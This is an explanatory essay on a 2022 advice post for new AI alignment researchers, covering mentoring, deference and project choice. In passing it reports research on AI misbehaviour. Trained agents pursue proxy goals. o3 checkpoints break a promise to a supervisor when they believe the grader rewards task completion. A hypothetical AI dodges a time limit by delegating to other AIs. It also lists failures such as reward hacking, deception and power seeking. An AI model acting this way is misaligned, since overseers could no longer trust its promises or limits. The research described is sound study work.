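# "7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into": the 2022 post and its advice

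## The post, its authors and where its advice came from

"7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into" is a four-minute advice essay that Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen published on 27 September 2022. It is about people who have just begun research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. Wasil and Larsen describe seven mistakes they had noticed in these newcomers, and sometimes in experienced researchers, and offer a suggestion for each. They cite no interviews and give no counts. They report a pattern they think they have seen, hence the "(we think)" in the title.

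The post went up on LessWrong, a discussion site where a good deal of the alignment field argues in public. By September 2026 LessWrong showed 180 points for it, a tally of weighted reader votes, and ten comments: a warm reception, though not much of a discussion. Of the roughly fifty posts on the site from the three days up to its publication, only two have a higher score. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for people who work on the problem, carried it too, and there it had 56 points and no comments in November 2025. On the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) appeared as a crosspost under Wasil's username, Akash. An undated copy shows 73 points and eight comments. (Wasil's account now has the name Orpheus16, which is why later listings credit the post to that name.)

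### The seven traps

In the post's own order, the mistakes are:

1. Thinking one has to be up to date with the literature before contributing ideas.
2. Pursuing proxy goals, such as getting better at machine learning, and forgetting the final aim they were meant to serve.
3. Assuming, when something makes no sense, that one is too stupid for it, when the writer may be unclear, confused or wrong.
4. Rarely challenging the ideas and frames of authority figures.
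5. Failing to distinguish intuitions from hypotheses, so that a disagreement stops at "we have different intuitions".
6. Working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help to solve alignment as a whole.
7. Spending too long on the mathematics and computer science behind alignment, or on degrees in them.

The post ends with the caveat that a reader can overcorrect for any of the seven traps and make the opposite mistake (the "law of equal and opposite advice").

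A *frame* is a way of dividing up a problem, and the post's example is the split into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what one wants. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Suppose a firm trains a system to run a warehouse and rewards it for parcels dispatched per hour. If the system dispatches empty boxes, that is an outer failure, because the firm chose a bad objective. If the firm instead rewards only correct deliveries, but every urgent parcel during training happens to have a red label, the system may learn to prioritise red labels. In a new warehouse where red means "fragile", it will then prioritise the wrong parcels, which is an inner failure because the objective was fine. The split is useful, but it is a model that somebody came up with, and trap 4 is largely that newcomers take it for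 a fact and set out to solve the two halves.

An *inside view* is an opinion based on one's own understanding of the arguments, which one could defend without citing who else holds it. *Deference* is adopting a belief or research direction because someone respected holds it. The post never uses the word "deference", but traps 3, 4 and 6 are almost entirely about it, and one of the post's two objections to borrowed agendas is that they don't help a person develop inside views. A month earlier, Larsen and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, had separated the two in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), a survey of the field's research approaches with opinions on each. They marked those opinions as independent impressions and warned that their all-things-considered views, which also give weight to what other people think, were much less certain.

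### A field without a textbook

The advice is easier to understand given the state of the field in 2022. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, called it "preparadigmatic" that September, meaning that its members had not agreed on methods or on what would count as progress. In the comments under *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he concluded that nobody was going to prove beyond doubt that a given approach fails, for the same reasons that nobody was going to prove that it works. Unlike chemistry students, who can check what a lecturer tells them, newcomers to alignment mostly had to rely on the judgement of senior people, who disagreed with one another.

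There were many newcomers to alignment research, and there was money to fund them. Wentworth wrote his essay in response to a suggestion he kept hearing, that funders should back nearly everyone who wanted to try alignment research. David Manheim, who commented on the essay, thought something close to this was already happening, since anyone "at all promising" and willing to learn could get paid for at least a few months of study and exploration. Another commenter asked how one defines "at all promising". On 27 September, the day the seven traps post appeared on LessWrong, one user of the site asked whether a PhD is necessary to contribute to a field, another asked how to know whether a PhD is the right path, and a third posted a summary and a review of a course on machine learning safety.

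Training programmes had emerged for these people, including MATS, then called SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 scholars and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online, then eight in Berkeley. The mentors came from OpenAI and several smaller organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

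Larsen was one of the scholars in Wentworth's group. In a testimonial on his MATS profile, he says he would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism alone, because he liked mathematics and had no inside view about which parts of alignment mattered. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to model exactly. It is also one of two examples in trap 6 of agendas people work on without knowing why. The other is Circuits, an attempt to take neural networks apart into small, understandable mechanisms. Trap 6 reads a lot like a description of Larsen in the spring of 2022, but the testimonial does not mention the post, so this connection is a guess.

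### Wentworth's summer group

Wentworth used the summer to test his ideas about how to produce strong researchers, and described them in *MATS Models* (2022). He put his trainees in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator". He argued that research needs both theory and experiment. The space of possible theories is enormous and almost all of them are wrong, so a researcher needs a great deal of information to narrow it down. Experiments supply that information, but blind experimenting in a complicated world would take far too many of them, so researchers need theory to choose which ones to run. Since few people are good at both, Wentworth paired specialists. In his experience, three was also about the most people who could work on the same thing at once without someone being left to watch.

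The third role comes partly from Soares. Wentworth describes turning a vague intuition into a precise claim as the hard step in theoretical work, and credits Soares with the claim that at most two people can take part in it, the second only as a facilitator. The facilitator asks for examples, repeats the idea back and tries to restate it, but must not steer, propose solutions or point out failure modes, because a listener can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one. Wentworth adds that the description is his own and that he had not asked Soares whether he endorsed it. The seven traps post similarly advises researchers to write down their naive ideas before reading everything, because other people's frames are hard to ignore afterwards.

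The best-known exercise of the summer was "train a shoulder John". A shoulder advisor is an imagined version of a real person, realistic enough to help predict what that person would say. Trainees presented research ideas to Wentworth while the others tried to predict his feedback before he gave it. They did this for two days, then for a third with Yudkowsky. Three of the trainees, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, report in *How (not) to choose a research project* (2022) that the effect lasted. Some weeks later, they were listing rules of thumb for choosing projects and had run out of ideas. Chu then put on a stand-in for Wentworth's hat, pretended to be him, and added five more rules within minutes.

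The post warns against authority figures, but the training that preceded it included an exercise in imitating a mentor, Wentworth. He says he called the intensive days "building a John model" so that trainees would keep the model separate from their own opinions. He otherwise gave them very little feedback on the substance of their ideas, because he did not want them to get into the habit of deferring to him. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, was not sure the separation would work. He thought the field had on average suffered from too many people training their "shoulder Eliezers", which pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth answered that he had several times disagreed with a participant and been told that their John model had predicted his objection. This suggests the participant still had their own opinion, but it doesn't address Kulveit's point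 about concepts, because a person can disagree with Yudkowsky on every question while still asking only Yudkowsky's questions. Wentworth conceded that his evidence was not quite direct.

The clearest link between this training and the post is the "alignment game tree", an exercise in which people propose solutions to alignment, break them and patch them. Larsen's group did it that summer, and the post recommends it as the remedy for trap 6.

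### How much came from MIRI

Yudkowsky and Soares had some influence on Larsen through Wentworth, though this does not necessarily make the seven traps MIRI's advice. That influence included the day with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea about facilitators. Soares also recommended an exercise that inspired one of Wentworth's, in which trainees write down everything they can think of about a topic in one giant text file. Yudkowsky's questioning affected at least one team. Garrett, Chu and Johannes planned to improve on information theory, partly by adapting infra-Bayesianism. When Yudkowsky asked them for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, they did not have a good one, and they went back to choosing a project. They published this account seven weeks before the seven traps appeared, and it could illustrate the second trap or the sixth.

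The evidence on Wasil's side is thinner and dates from later. By February 2023 he was suggesting that newcomers work through Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", a 2022 essay on why alignment is likely to fail, and write down where they agreed and disagreed. The essay was also background reading for Wentworth's next group of trainees, in the autumn of 2022. By then the text-file exercise was called "Nate's Giant Text File Technique", as a participant recorded in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022). These examples show that the authors' circle read and borrowed from MIRI, but they come too late to have been sources for the September post.

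Larsen started working at MIRI only after the post. MATS lists him in a second cohort, in winter 2023, with Soares as mentor. Thomas Kwa, who was on the small MIRI team that Soares loosely mentored, says in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue, that the team brought Larsen on from MATS "around January", about three months after the post.

MIRI also published its debates with other researchers. The "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations" are a series of lightly edited chat logs in which Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI debate researchers from elsewhere, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. Most of the exchanges took place between September and November 2021, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that the last of them were out. They debate how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI will progress. Christiano, for instance,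 expected existing techniques to scale up steadily and somewhat predictably, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to come by surprise and move very fast. The closest thing to advice for beginners is in a companion discussion that MIRI lists as context, where Yudkowsky, who saw almost no progress in the field, names finding more exceptional researchers with new ideas as one of the few useful things to do.

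Wasil and Larsen do not cite these conversations, and their post credits no discussion with anyone at MIRI. The post mentions MIRI once, in trap 7, where its two examples of what people spend too long on are MIRI's list of recommended courses and the study guide by Wentworth, Larsen's mentor. The sources support only an indirect influence from MIRI, through Wentworth's training, on part of the post's outlook and perhaps on trap 6.

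### The 2023 collection

On 15 February 2023, Wasil published a reading list of eleven pieces for people with up to about two years in the field, with the seven traps post first. In *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), he describes the selection as cherry-picked and mostly his own writing, and he wrote or co-wrote six of the eleven pieces. The list covers frames, tools and ways of thinking, and leaves the technical content of alignment to two existing courses. In the epigraph, the researcher Abram Demski hopes that readers will "actually solve the problem, not just follow directions".

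The third item on the list is Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), which he wrote in response to the questions people kept asking him about their project ideas. In it, he tells researchers to find the "Hard Parts" of alignment and work on them. That phrase is Wentworth's and does not occur in the seven traps post, though people often attach it to the traps as well.

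## When to trust other people's ideas

Newcomers to alignment have to decide how much to believe when they read work by people who know more than they do. Wasil and Larsen think newcomers get this wrong in traps 3, 4 and 5 by accepting something too early, whether it is a confusing text, a standard set of categories or a feeling about who is right.

### Texts that make no sense

Someone in trap 3 cannot follow a text and assumes the fault is their own, though the writer may be unclear, confused or wrong. Wasil and Larsen advise giving each of these explanations some probability, then asking people one respects to explain the idea and its jargon as they would to an intelligent high school student. If a friend can do this easily, the text was probably just badly written, but if nobody can, the idea itself is suspect.

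Some invented numbers show how much this check is worth. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.7 that the idea in a text is sound and 0.3 that it is faulty. A respected person who tries to explain a sound idea fails with probability 0.2, since people have off days. With a faulty idea the probability is 0.7, and no higher, because people can talk fluently about things that make no sense. The reader asks three people and all three fail:

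P(faulty) = (0.3 × 0.7³) / (0.3 × 0.7³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) = 0.1029 / 0.1085 ≈ 0.95

The probability would have been 0.6 after one failure and 0.84 after two. So a reader who began by trusting the text should now be fairly sure that the fault isn't theirs.

The cubes in that formula assume that the three people fail independently. If all three learned the idea from the same person and repeat her explanation, they will succeed or fail together, so asking the second and third adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.6. A 50% chance that they share a source is enough to lower it to about 0.68. Three independent people would all fail on a sound idea only 8 times in 1,000, but three people repeating one explanation would all fail 200 times in 1,000, so their failure is much weaker evidence against the idea. It is therefore worth asking each person where they learned the idea before counting how many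 succeed or fail.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2022 essay. He works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't be convinced by Alice alone, but he sees that two people believe it and joins in, and then Charlie sees three. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 interview study, tried to guard against this by asking participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. That should reduce conscious deference, but it can't do much about agreement between participants who built their models from the same essays.

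### Categories that everyone uses

Trap 4 is about frames, such as the split into inner and outer alignment. Wasil and Larsen warn that a frame can be unhelpful, or helpful but worse than an alternative, and advise newcomers to notice when they rely on the same frames as everyone else.

Whether a researcher takes the split between inner and outer failures as a fact or as a model matters most when they have to decide what to do about a failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave competent answers to questions its developers never meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture that InstructGPT had learned the wrong goal, an inner failure, and that the reward was not to blame. A researcher who takes the split as a fact may spend a long time deciding which kind of failure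 this was, while one who takes it as a model can ask what human raters did with such questions in training. If the raters gave high scores to helpful answers about crime, the developers should change the ratings. If the raters never saw such questions, the developers should add some. The developers can make both changes if needed, without settling which kind of failure it was.

Some failures hardly fit the split. Suppose the warehouse system from the previous section has learned to do whatever it believes will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how it can go wrong whether or not the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, is perfect. If the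 grader is imperfect, the system pursues what looks correct over what is correct, which seems like an outer failure. Even with a perfect grader, the system may misbehave where its outputs aren't graded, which seems like an inner failure.

The usual remedy for an inner failure is to add training cases in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, such as urgent parcels with blue labels. A reward-seeking system will pass those cases too if it guesses correctly what the grader wants. The usual remedy for an outer failure is a better scoring rule, but that improves the system's behaviour only while someone is scoring it. A researcher who had classified the problem as either an inner or an outer failure would probably have started with a remedy that leaves the reward-seeking in place.

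People can take the category of reward-seeking too seriously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the field hasn't defined it carefully enough. Someone who thinks only about AIs that care about reward will miss similar motivations that are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

### From an intuition to an experiment

In the post's example of trap 5, Alice and Bob disagree about whether analogies with evolution are useful. They agree that they "just have different intuitions" and move on. Wasil and Larsen say this is unacceptable in other sciences, and suggest asking where an intuition comes from and whether any hypotheses follow from it.

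The analogy is roughly that natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and it produced humans, who want food, sex and love. Humans now understand genes, but most still don't care about spreading theirs, and many use contraception. Similarly, developers who train an AI for one thing may get an AI that pursues something else that accompanied it during training.

Alice could turn this into a prediction. If an agent trains in a world where the intended goal always coincides with an easier one, and the two later diverge, the agent will competently pursue the easier one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by the time the post appeared. They cite evolution as an illustration, but they also state two conditions that the failure requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills,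 and a proxy must match the intended goal in training and diverge from it later.

Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, competently avoiding obstacles on the way. The coin still influenced the agent somewhat, since the agent missed it less often than one that could not see coins would have.

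Another of their experiments is closer to the story about evolution. An agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. It had come to pursue keys, once only a means to the reward, for their own sake, much as people do with rich food.

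These results give Alice her existence proof, but they also partly support Bob. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. The training method matters too, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Standard training maximises the average score, so an agent can fail on a few unusual levels and still do well. Those failures count for more if training instead minimises the worst *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. In small grid worlds the regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not find the ideal policy every time. The fact that evolution produced proxy goals is therefore not enough to show that training will, because whether an agent learns a proxy depends on details that differ between evolution and machine learning,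 and from one training method to another.

CoinRun is a toy setting by 2026 standards, but Højmark and colleagues have tested a related prediction on a much larger model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, so the more of it a model has had, the more its behaviour should depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. The researchers used checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

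The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, because simply telling a capable model what its grader likes might make it suspect a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task.

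| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So the late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed that honesty scored well. The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to anyone the documents described. But the growth was weaker and less certain on some evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

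Bob can fairly point out that nobody needed evolution to predict this. The hypothesis follows from how reinforcement learning works, which is a good reason to prefer it to the analogy.

### What the experiments leave open

Much of the remaining argument is about a stronger claim, the "sharp left turn". On this view, an AI's capabilities will at some point leap ahead, as human civilisation did in a very short part of evolutionary time, and its good behaviour will not keep up. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from human history to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that his standard is too strict. If we had to drop a historical comparison whenever we understand its mechanism and that mechanism doesn't apply directly to AI, we would have to drop most such comparisons.

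Other critics dispute the example itself. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence has been an enormous success in evolutionary terms, since there are so many of us. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique from 2026, adds that a stronger reproductive drive might have left fewer humans alive today, because raising children who survive takes much more than a drive to reproduce.

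The post's advice is harder to follow here. Both sides accept that people use contraception and that there are billions of people, but they disagree about which fact counts. A coin game also can't show what happens when an AI's capabilities increase suddenly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the case for catastrophe in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* untestable. Trap 5 is still worth avoiding in such a dispute, because if Alice and Bob separate the testable claim from the stronger one, they at least learn which of their disagreements an experiment could reduce.

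A commenter on the seven traps post replied that it is often better to follow an intuition into research than to debate it. This is mostly good advice. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive questions. Alice can train an agent on a coin game without Bob's permission, and her result will probably teach him more than another hour of argument would. The advice applies less well when an intuition is a reason for *not* trying something, because there may never be a result.

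Pope and Wentworth had argued about that case a few weeks earlier, in the comments on Wentworth's essay about newcomers' bad ideas. Wentworth thought people put too much faith in the "Official Experiment". He argued that we already have a great deal of evidence about similar cases, even if it is hard to lay out. Pope answered that reasoning correctly without experiments is very difficult and that the field dismisses ideas too quickly, often for wrong reasons. His example was an AI rewarded whenever its user smiles. He thought this was a terrible idea and expected it to fail, but he also thought nobody had clearly explained the mechanism that would make failure certain. Wentworth may well be right about the evidence, but a newcomer who cannot see it can only accept his conclusion by deferring to him.

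### The case for deference

Nanda's essay is partly a warning about the opposite mistake. As he entered the field, people told him to form an inside view, and he took this to mean he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was useful. He became anxious and paralyzed, and almost gave up. Three internships in a row and many conversations helped, and he then took a job in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) without being sure it was the best choice.

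He was also unconvinced that thinking for oneself leads to truer beliefs. He wrote that it isn't hard to find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer, and that one can average several of their views. He valued inside views more for motivation and research quality. His follow-up, *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, has a section headed "Inside Views are Overrated".

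Rohin Shah, one of the researchers in the MIRI conversations, replied to that section. He thought Nanda was judging inside views by the wrong standard, because their main use is to make good research possible. In his example, a newcomer asks an expert what to work on and hears "robustness", which is the expert's one-word summary of a detailed picture of the problem. A newcomer who starts a robustness project straight away will probably improve a kind of robustness that the expert didn't have in mind and that does nothing for alignment.

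Suppose the newcomer thinks it over and comes to favour a different topic. If he had to bet on which topic matters more, Shah says, he should bet on the expert's. But he might have a 1% chance of useful progress on her topic, which he doesn't understand, and a 50% chance on his own. Her topic would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for that, and it probably isn't. (Shah makes an exception for a newcomer whom the expert is there to mentor.)

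Nanda's and Shah's views were closer than the heading suggests. Nanda agreed that people who want to lead alignment research need an inside view, but said he was also writing for people in policy, operations and community building. When Shah asked how many people find trying to form an inside view as unhealthy as Nanda had, Nanda guessed 40%, though he admitted that he mostly heard from those who did. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment*, a guide by someone who had spent about 75 hours on the subject, recommends reading both.

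Shah's distinction between betting and working seems the most useful thing in the exchange, and it makes traps 3 and 4 somewhat less of a problem. A newcomer can believe that an expert is probably right and still refuse to build on a claim they don't understand. Nanda adds that whom to believe depends on whether that person would find out if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. Alignment researchers in 2022 had no agreed methods, so in this respect they were much more like the philosophers.

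### Borrowed concepts

Nanda did more than defer to other people's conclusions. When he worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's conceptual frameworks as he could. Kulveit was worried about this kind of borrowing when he raised "shoulder Eliezers". Wentworth answered that his trainees could still disagree with him, but they could do so and still have borrowed his frameworks.

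Nanda and Kulveit can both be right, because Nanda was talking about himself and Kulveit about the field. A beginner who borrows a good researcher's concepts will probably do better work that year. But if most beginners borrow from the same researcher, many people in the field would miss the same mistake, like the three explainers who had the same teacher.

Two other readers of Wentworth's essay raised a version of this about rejected ideas. Radford Neal asked what happens if the standard reason for dismissing an idea is flawed. A newcomer who is used to hearing dismissals from a mentor may never look for the flaw, and Neal thought it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one made in person. GeneSmith added that hearing a plausible explanation makes an error harder to discover, and that the most talented newcomers would compete for places on the programmes that supply such explanations.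 Wentworth replied that he was proposing something different. He thinks it best to look for holes in one's plans with a group of peers, and to go to experienced people only occasionally. GeneSmith accepted the answer. Working with peers addresses the habit of obeying a mentor, but peers who have all read the same essays can still miss the same flaws.

People from other fields are one remedy, since they bring different concepts. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, made this point in a comment on Akash's EA Forum crosspost of the seven traps. He thought that people who have already had a successful career elsewhere may be much less prone to traps 3 to 6. Their own trap is to believe that alignment research would go five times faster if only "these alignment kids" understood their pet field, and Miller admitted that he had occasionally fallen into it.

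## Choosing what to work on

In trap 2, new researchers take on a project because it looks like progress, and in trap 6, because a senior researcher gave it to them. In both cases, they may work hard for months without being able to say how the result would help.

### Proxy goals

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps that should lead from a piece of work to its final aim. Wasil and Larsen often saw newcomers start projects of three months or more without one. Their main example is learning machine learning. They don't object to it, but they think learners should know why they are doing it, which parts of alignment they hope to solve with it, and which specific skills those parts need. Learners should also have some idea of how long to spend, what else to learn, and what evidence would lead them to stop or continue.

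Suppose Dana plans to spend six months "getting good at machine learning". When she tries to answer these questions, she realises she wants to find out whether a model's written reasoning reveals when it is cheating on a task. To do that, she must be able to retrain a small model and measure how often its reasoning mentions the cheating, but she doesn't need to know how to build a large model from scratch. She gives herself eight weeks and will stop early if she can reproduce a published result of this kind. The new plan may still be bad, but it is specific enough for other people to point out its flaws.

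Without answers like these, a researcher can easily start pursuing an intermediate aim instead of the final one, as the maze-running agent in the previous section came to collect keys it had no use for. Wasil and Larsen count even "solve inner alignment" as a proxy, because the real goal is for humanity to survive and keep the value of the far future. Sharmake, who commented on Akash's crosspost, replied that a total solution to inner alignment would make the rest of the problem far easier, if not trivial. If so, solving inner alignment is a very good proxy, but a researcher still needs that argument to justify working on it.

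The post also warns that people who insist on a clear story from start to finish may end up doing nothing. Even a plan with five steps, each 70% likely to work, succeeds only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and many research plans are less likely to succeed than that. Low odds are a poor reason for a researcher to drop a project, since the alternatives also depend on many steps. Listing the steps is more useful for finding the weakest one, which the researcher may be able to test in a week.

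### Borrowed agendas

A *research agenda* is a set of connected projects based on one view of the problem. According to the post, new researchers who work on a senior researcher's agenda without knowing why it would help do little to develop their inside view, and they find the research harder because they don't know what constraints a solution has to meet.

The second objection is easy to underrate. Suppose a mentor asks a newcomer to build a lie detector, a program that reads a language model's internal activity and reports whether the model believes what it is writing. The newcomer raises its accuracy from 90% to 97% on true and false statements about geography. But the mentor wanted it to work on statements that people can't check, written by a model that may have learned to fool the detector. A newcomer who knew this would have given up a few points of accuracy for a method that did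 not need people to label the answers.

As a remedy, Wasil and Larsen suggest that new researchers try to solve the whole alignment problem, noticing which barriers all their solutions run into and which tools they have. Wasil and Larsen expect the solutions to be bad, since the purpose is to learn what any agenda has to overcome. They recommend the alignment game tree as an exercise for this.

In the version that Wentworth describes in *MATS Models*, the players also weigh the evidence for and against any assumption behind a proposal. The tree of proposals, failures and patches soon becomes unmanageable, and they then look for bottlenecks that keep recurring. *Alignment Game Tree*, an unsigned set of notes from one such game, has a good example:

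1. Proposal: build an AI that does one small task, with a five-minute limit and few resources, so that it can't do much damage.
2. Failure: the AI hands the task to a second AI, which has five minutes of its own and hands it to a third, or which has no limit at all.
3. Patch: make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes, so that delegating counts as doing worse.
4. Failure: somebody must now define "cares about doing it in 5min" rigorously, which may be just as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

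Two moves after the time limit, the players needed to give the AI a goal, though the limit had seemed to spare them from having to give it the right one. In other branches they tried learning human values from data, and having groups of AIs supervise slightly smarter ones. The question "how do we know" comes up five times in these branches, for example about whether the training worked or whether a smarter AI stays aligned. So the game has two recurring bottlenecks: putting a chosen goal into a system and checking that it is there. A newcomer who has found them can ask which one a mentor's agenda is meant to address.

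### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center, an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, had described a similar method in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell us what it knows. A "Builder" proposes a solution and a "Breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The solution must work even in the worst case, so any counterexample counts, however improbable.

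The report applied the method to a single sub-problem, whereas the game tree starts from the whole. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski recommends doing both. He points out that the field has established sub-problems but no plan that fits them together, so someone who solves one can't be confident the solution will be useful. He therefore suggests playing on the whole problem for a while before choosing a part. He also lets the Builder dismiss an improbable case, provided the Builder states this as an assumption.

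Demski adds that people often mistake the Breaker's objections for predictions. A reader of the alignment literature might conclude that researchers are sure an AI trained by reward will try to manipulate its own reward. The Breaker claims only that the reward cannot rule this out. A plan that relied on the AI manipulating its reward would be about as bad as one that relied on the AI not doing so.

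One reader objected that a player who keeps giving way to speculative dangers will end up with a tiny, contorted set of possible solutions. This reader would rather ask what conditions make the danger real, and then run experiments. Demski replied that the Builder can answer the Breaker with exactly such arguments, and that the bias might lie in how he plays the game. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues in the previous section partly support both positions. The late checkpoints of o3 did behave according to what they believed their grader wanted, so the Breaker's worry was realistic, but experiments were needed to show how strong the effect was and where it was weak.

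### Hard parts and streetlights

The post tells newcomers to look for barriers but doesn't name them or accuse the field of avoiding them. Soares had done both eleven weeks earlier in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He went through about a dozen plans and asked what each would do about the sharp left turn, when an AI's capabilities suddenly leap ahead. He wrote most of this as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

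One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that this assumes the hard part is already solved. He said nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at anything, even at making as much diamond as possible, and "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "truth". He had written in his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, that working out how to aim such an AI at all looks harder than working out where to aim it.

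Soares praised Wentworth's work for attacking the problem, though he expected it to fail, and said he would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas of that sort. He did not want everyone to adopt his own approach. He thought the problem was "normally hard" and that the danger was "death by problem not assailed", and he complained that most newcomers chose research whose stated goals had little to do with the difficult parts.

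Wentworth offered an explanation for this in a December 2024 essay. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. This habit is known as *streetlighting*, and it can happen without anyone being lazy. Suppose one newcomer takes on a hard problem and another takes on an easy one. After a few months, the first has mostly learned why the problem is hard and moves to something else, while the second has results and carries on. After several rounds, most of the people left are working on easy problems.

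This seems a plausible account of how a field could drift, but it would drift whether or not the easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth needs a separate argument, like Soares's, to show that they aren't. A newcomer could also follow the advice in trap 6 exactly, play the game tree for a week, and decide that Soares is wrong about the sharp left turn.

### The most common first idea

In September 2022, Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, whether by interpreting another AI's internals, finding problems in its plans or helping to design an aligned one. He called this a "Bad Idea". He also used it to argue against funding everybody, because funders who can't tell which newcomers will succeed want many independent bets, and they don't get them if three in four newcomers bet on the same thing.

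Evan Hubinger, whose own plan was among those Soares had criticised, thought these ideas were reasonable directions, though he agreed that nobody knew how to make them work. He objected that they are "entire research topics unto themselves" and so aren't ideas for solving alignment. Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, said he had learned the same thing about his own ideas, partly by doing the "shoulder John" exercise with someone at a conference.

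*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises a different objection, that such an assistant might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. It cites Soares's point that some necessary alignment work may be very hard to speed up.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of the idea. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated alignment researcher. For each of ten known failures, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy searched the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the small model on three to five public tests. The copies could read one another's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or use a stronger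 model's answers as training data.

Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The combined score is the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This defends against proxy goals, and it seems to have been necessary, because methods tuned on a single test did not generalise.

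| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants) | 96% |
| Deception (saying something it knows is false, under pressure) | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
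| Hallucination (making claims a source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

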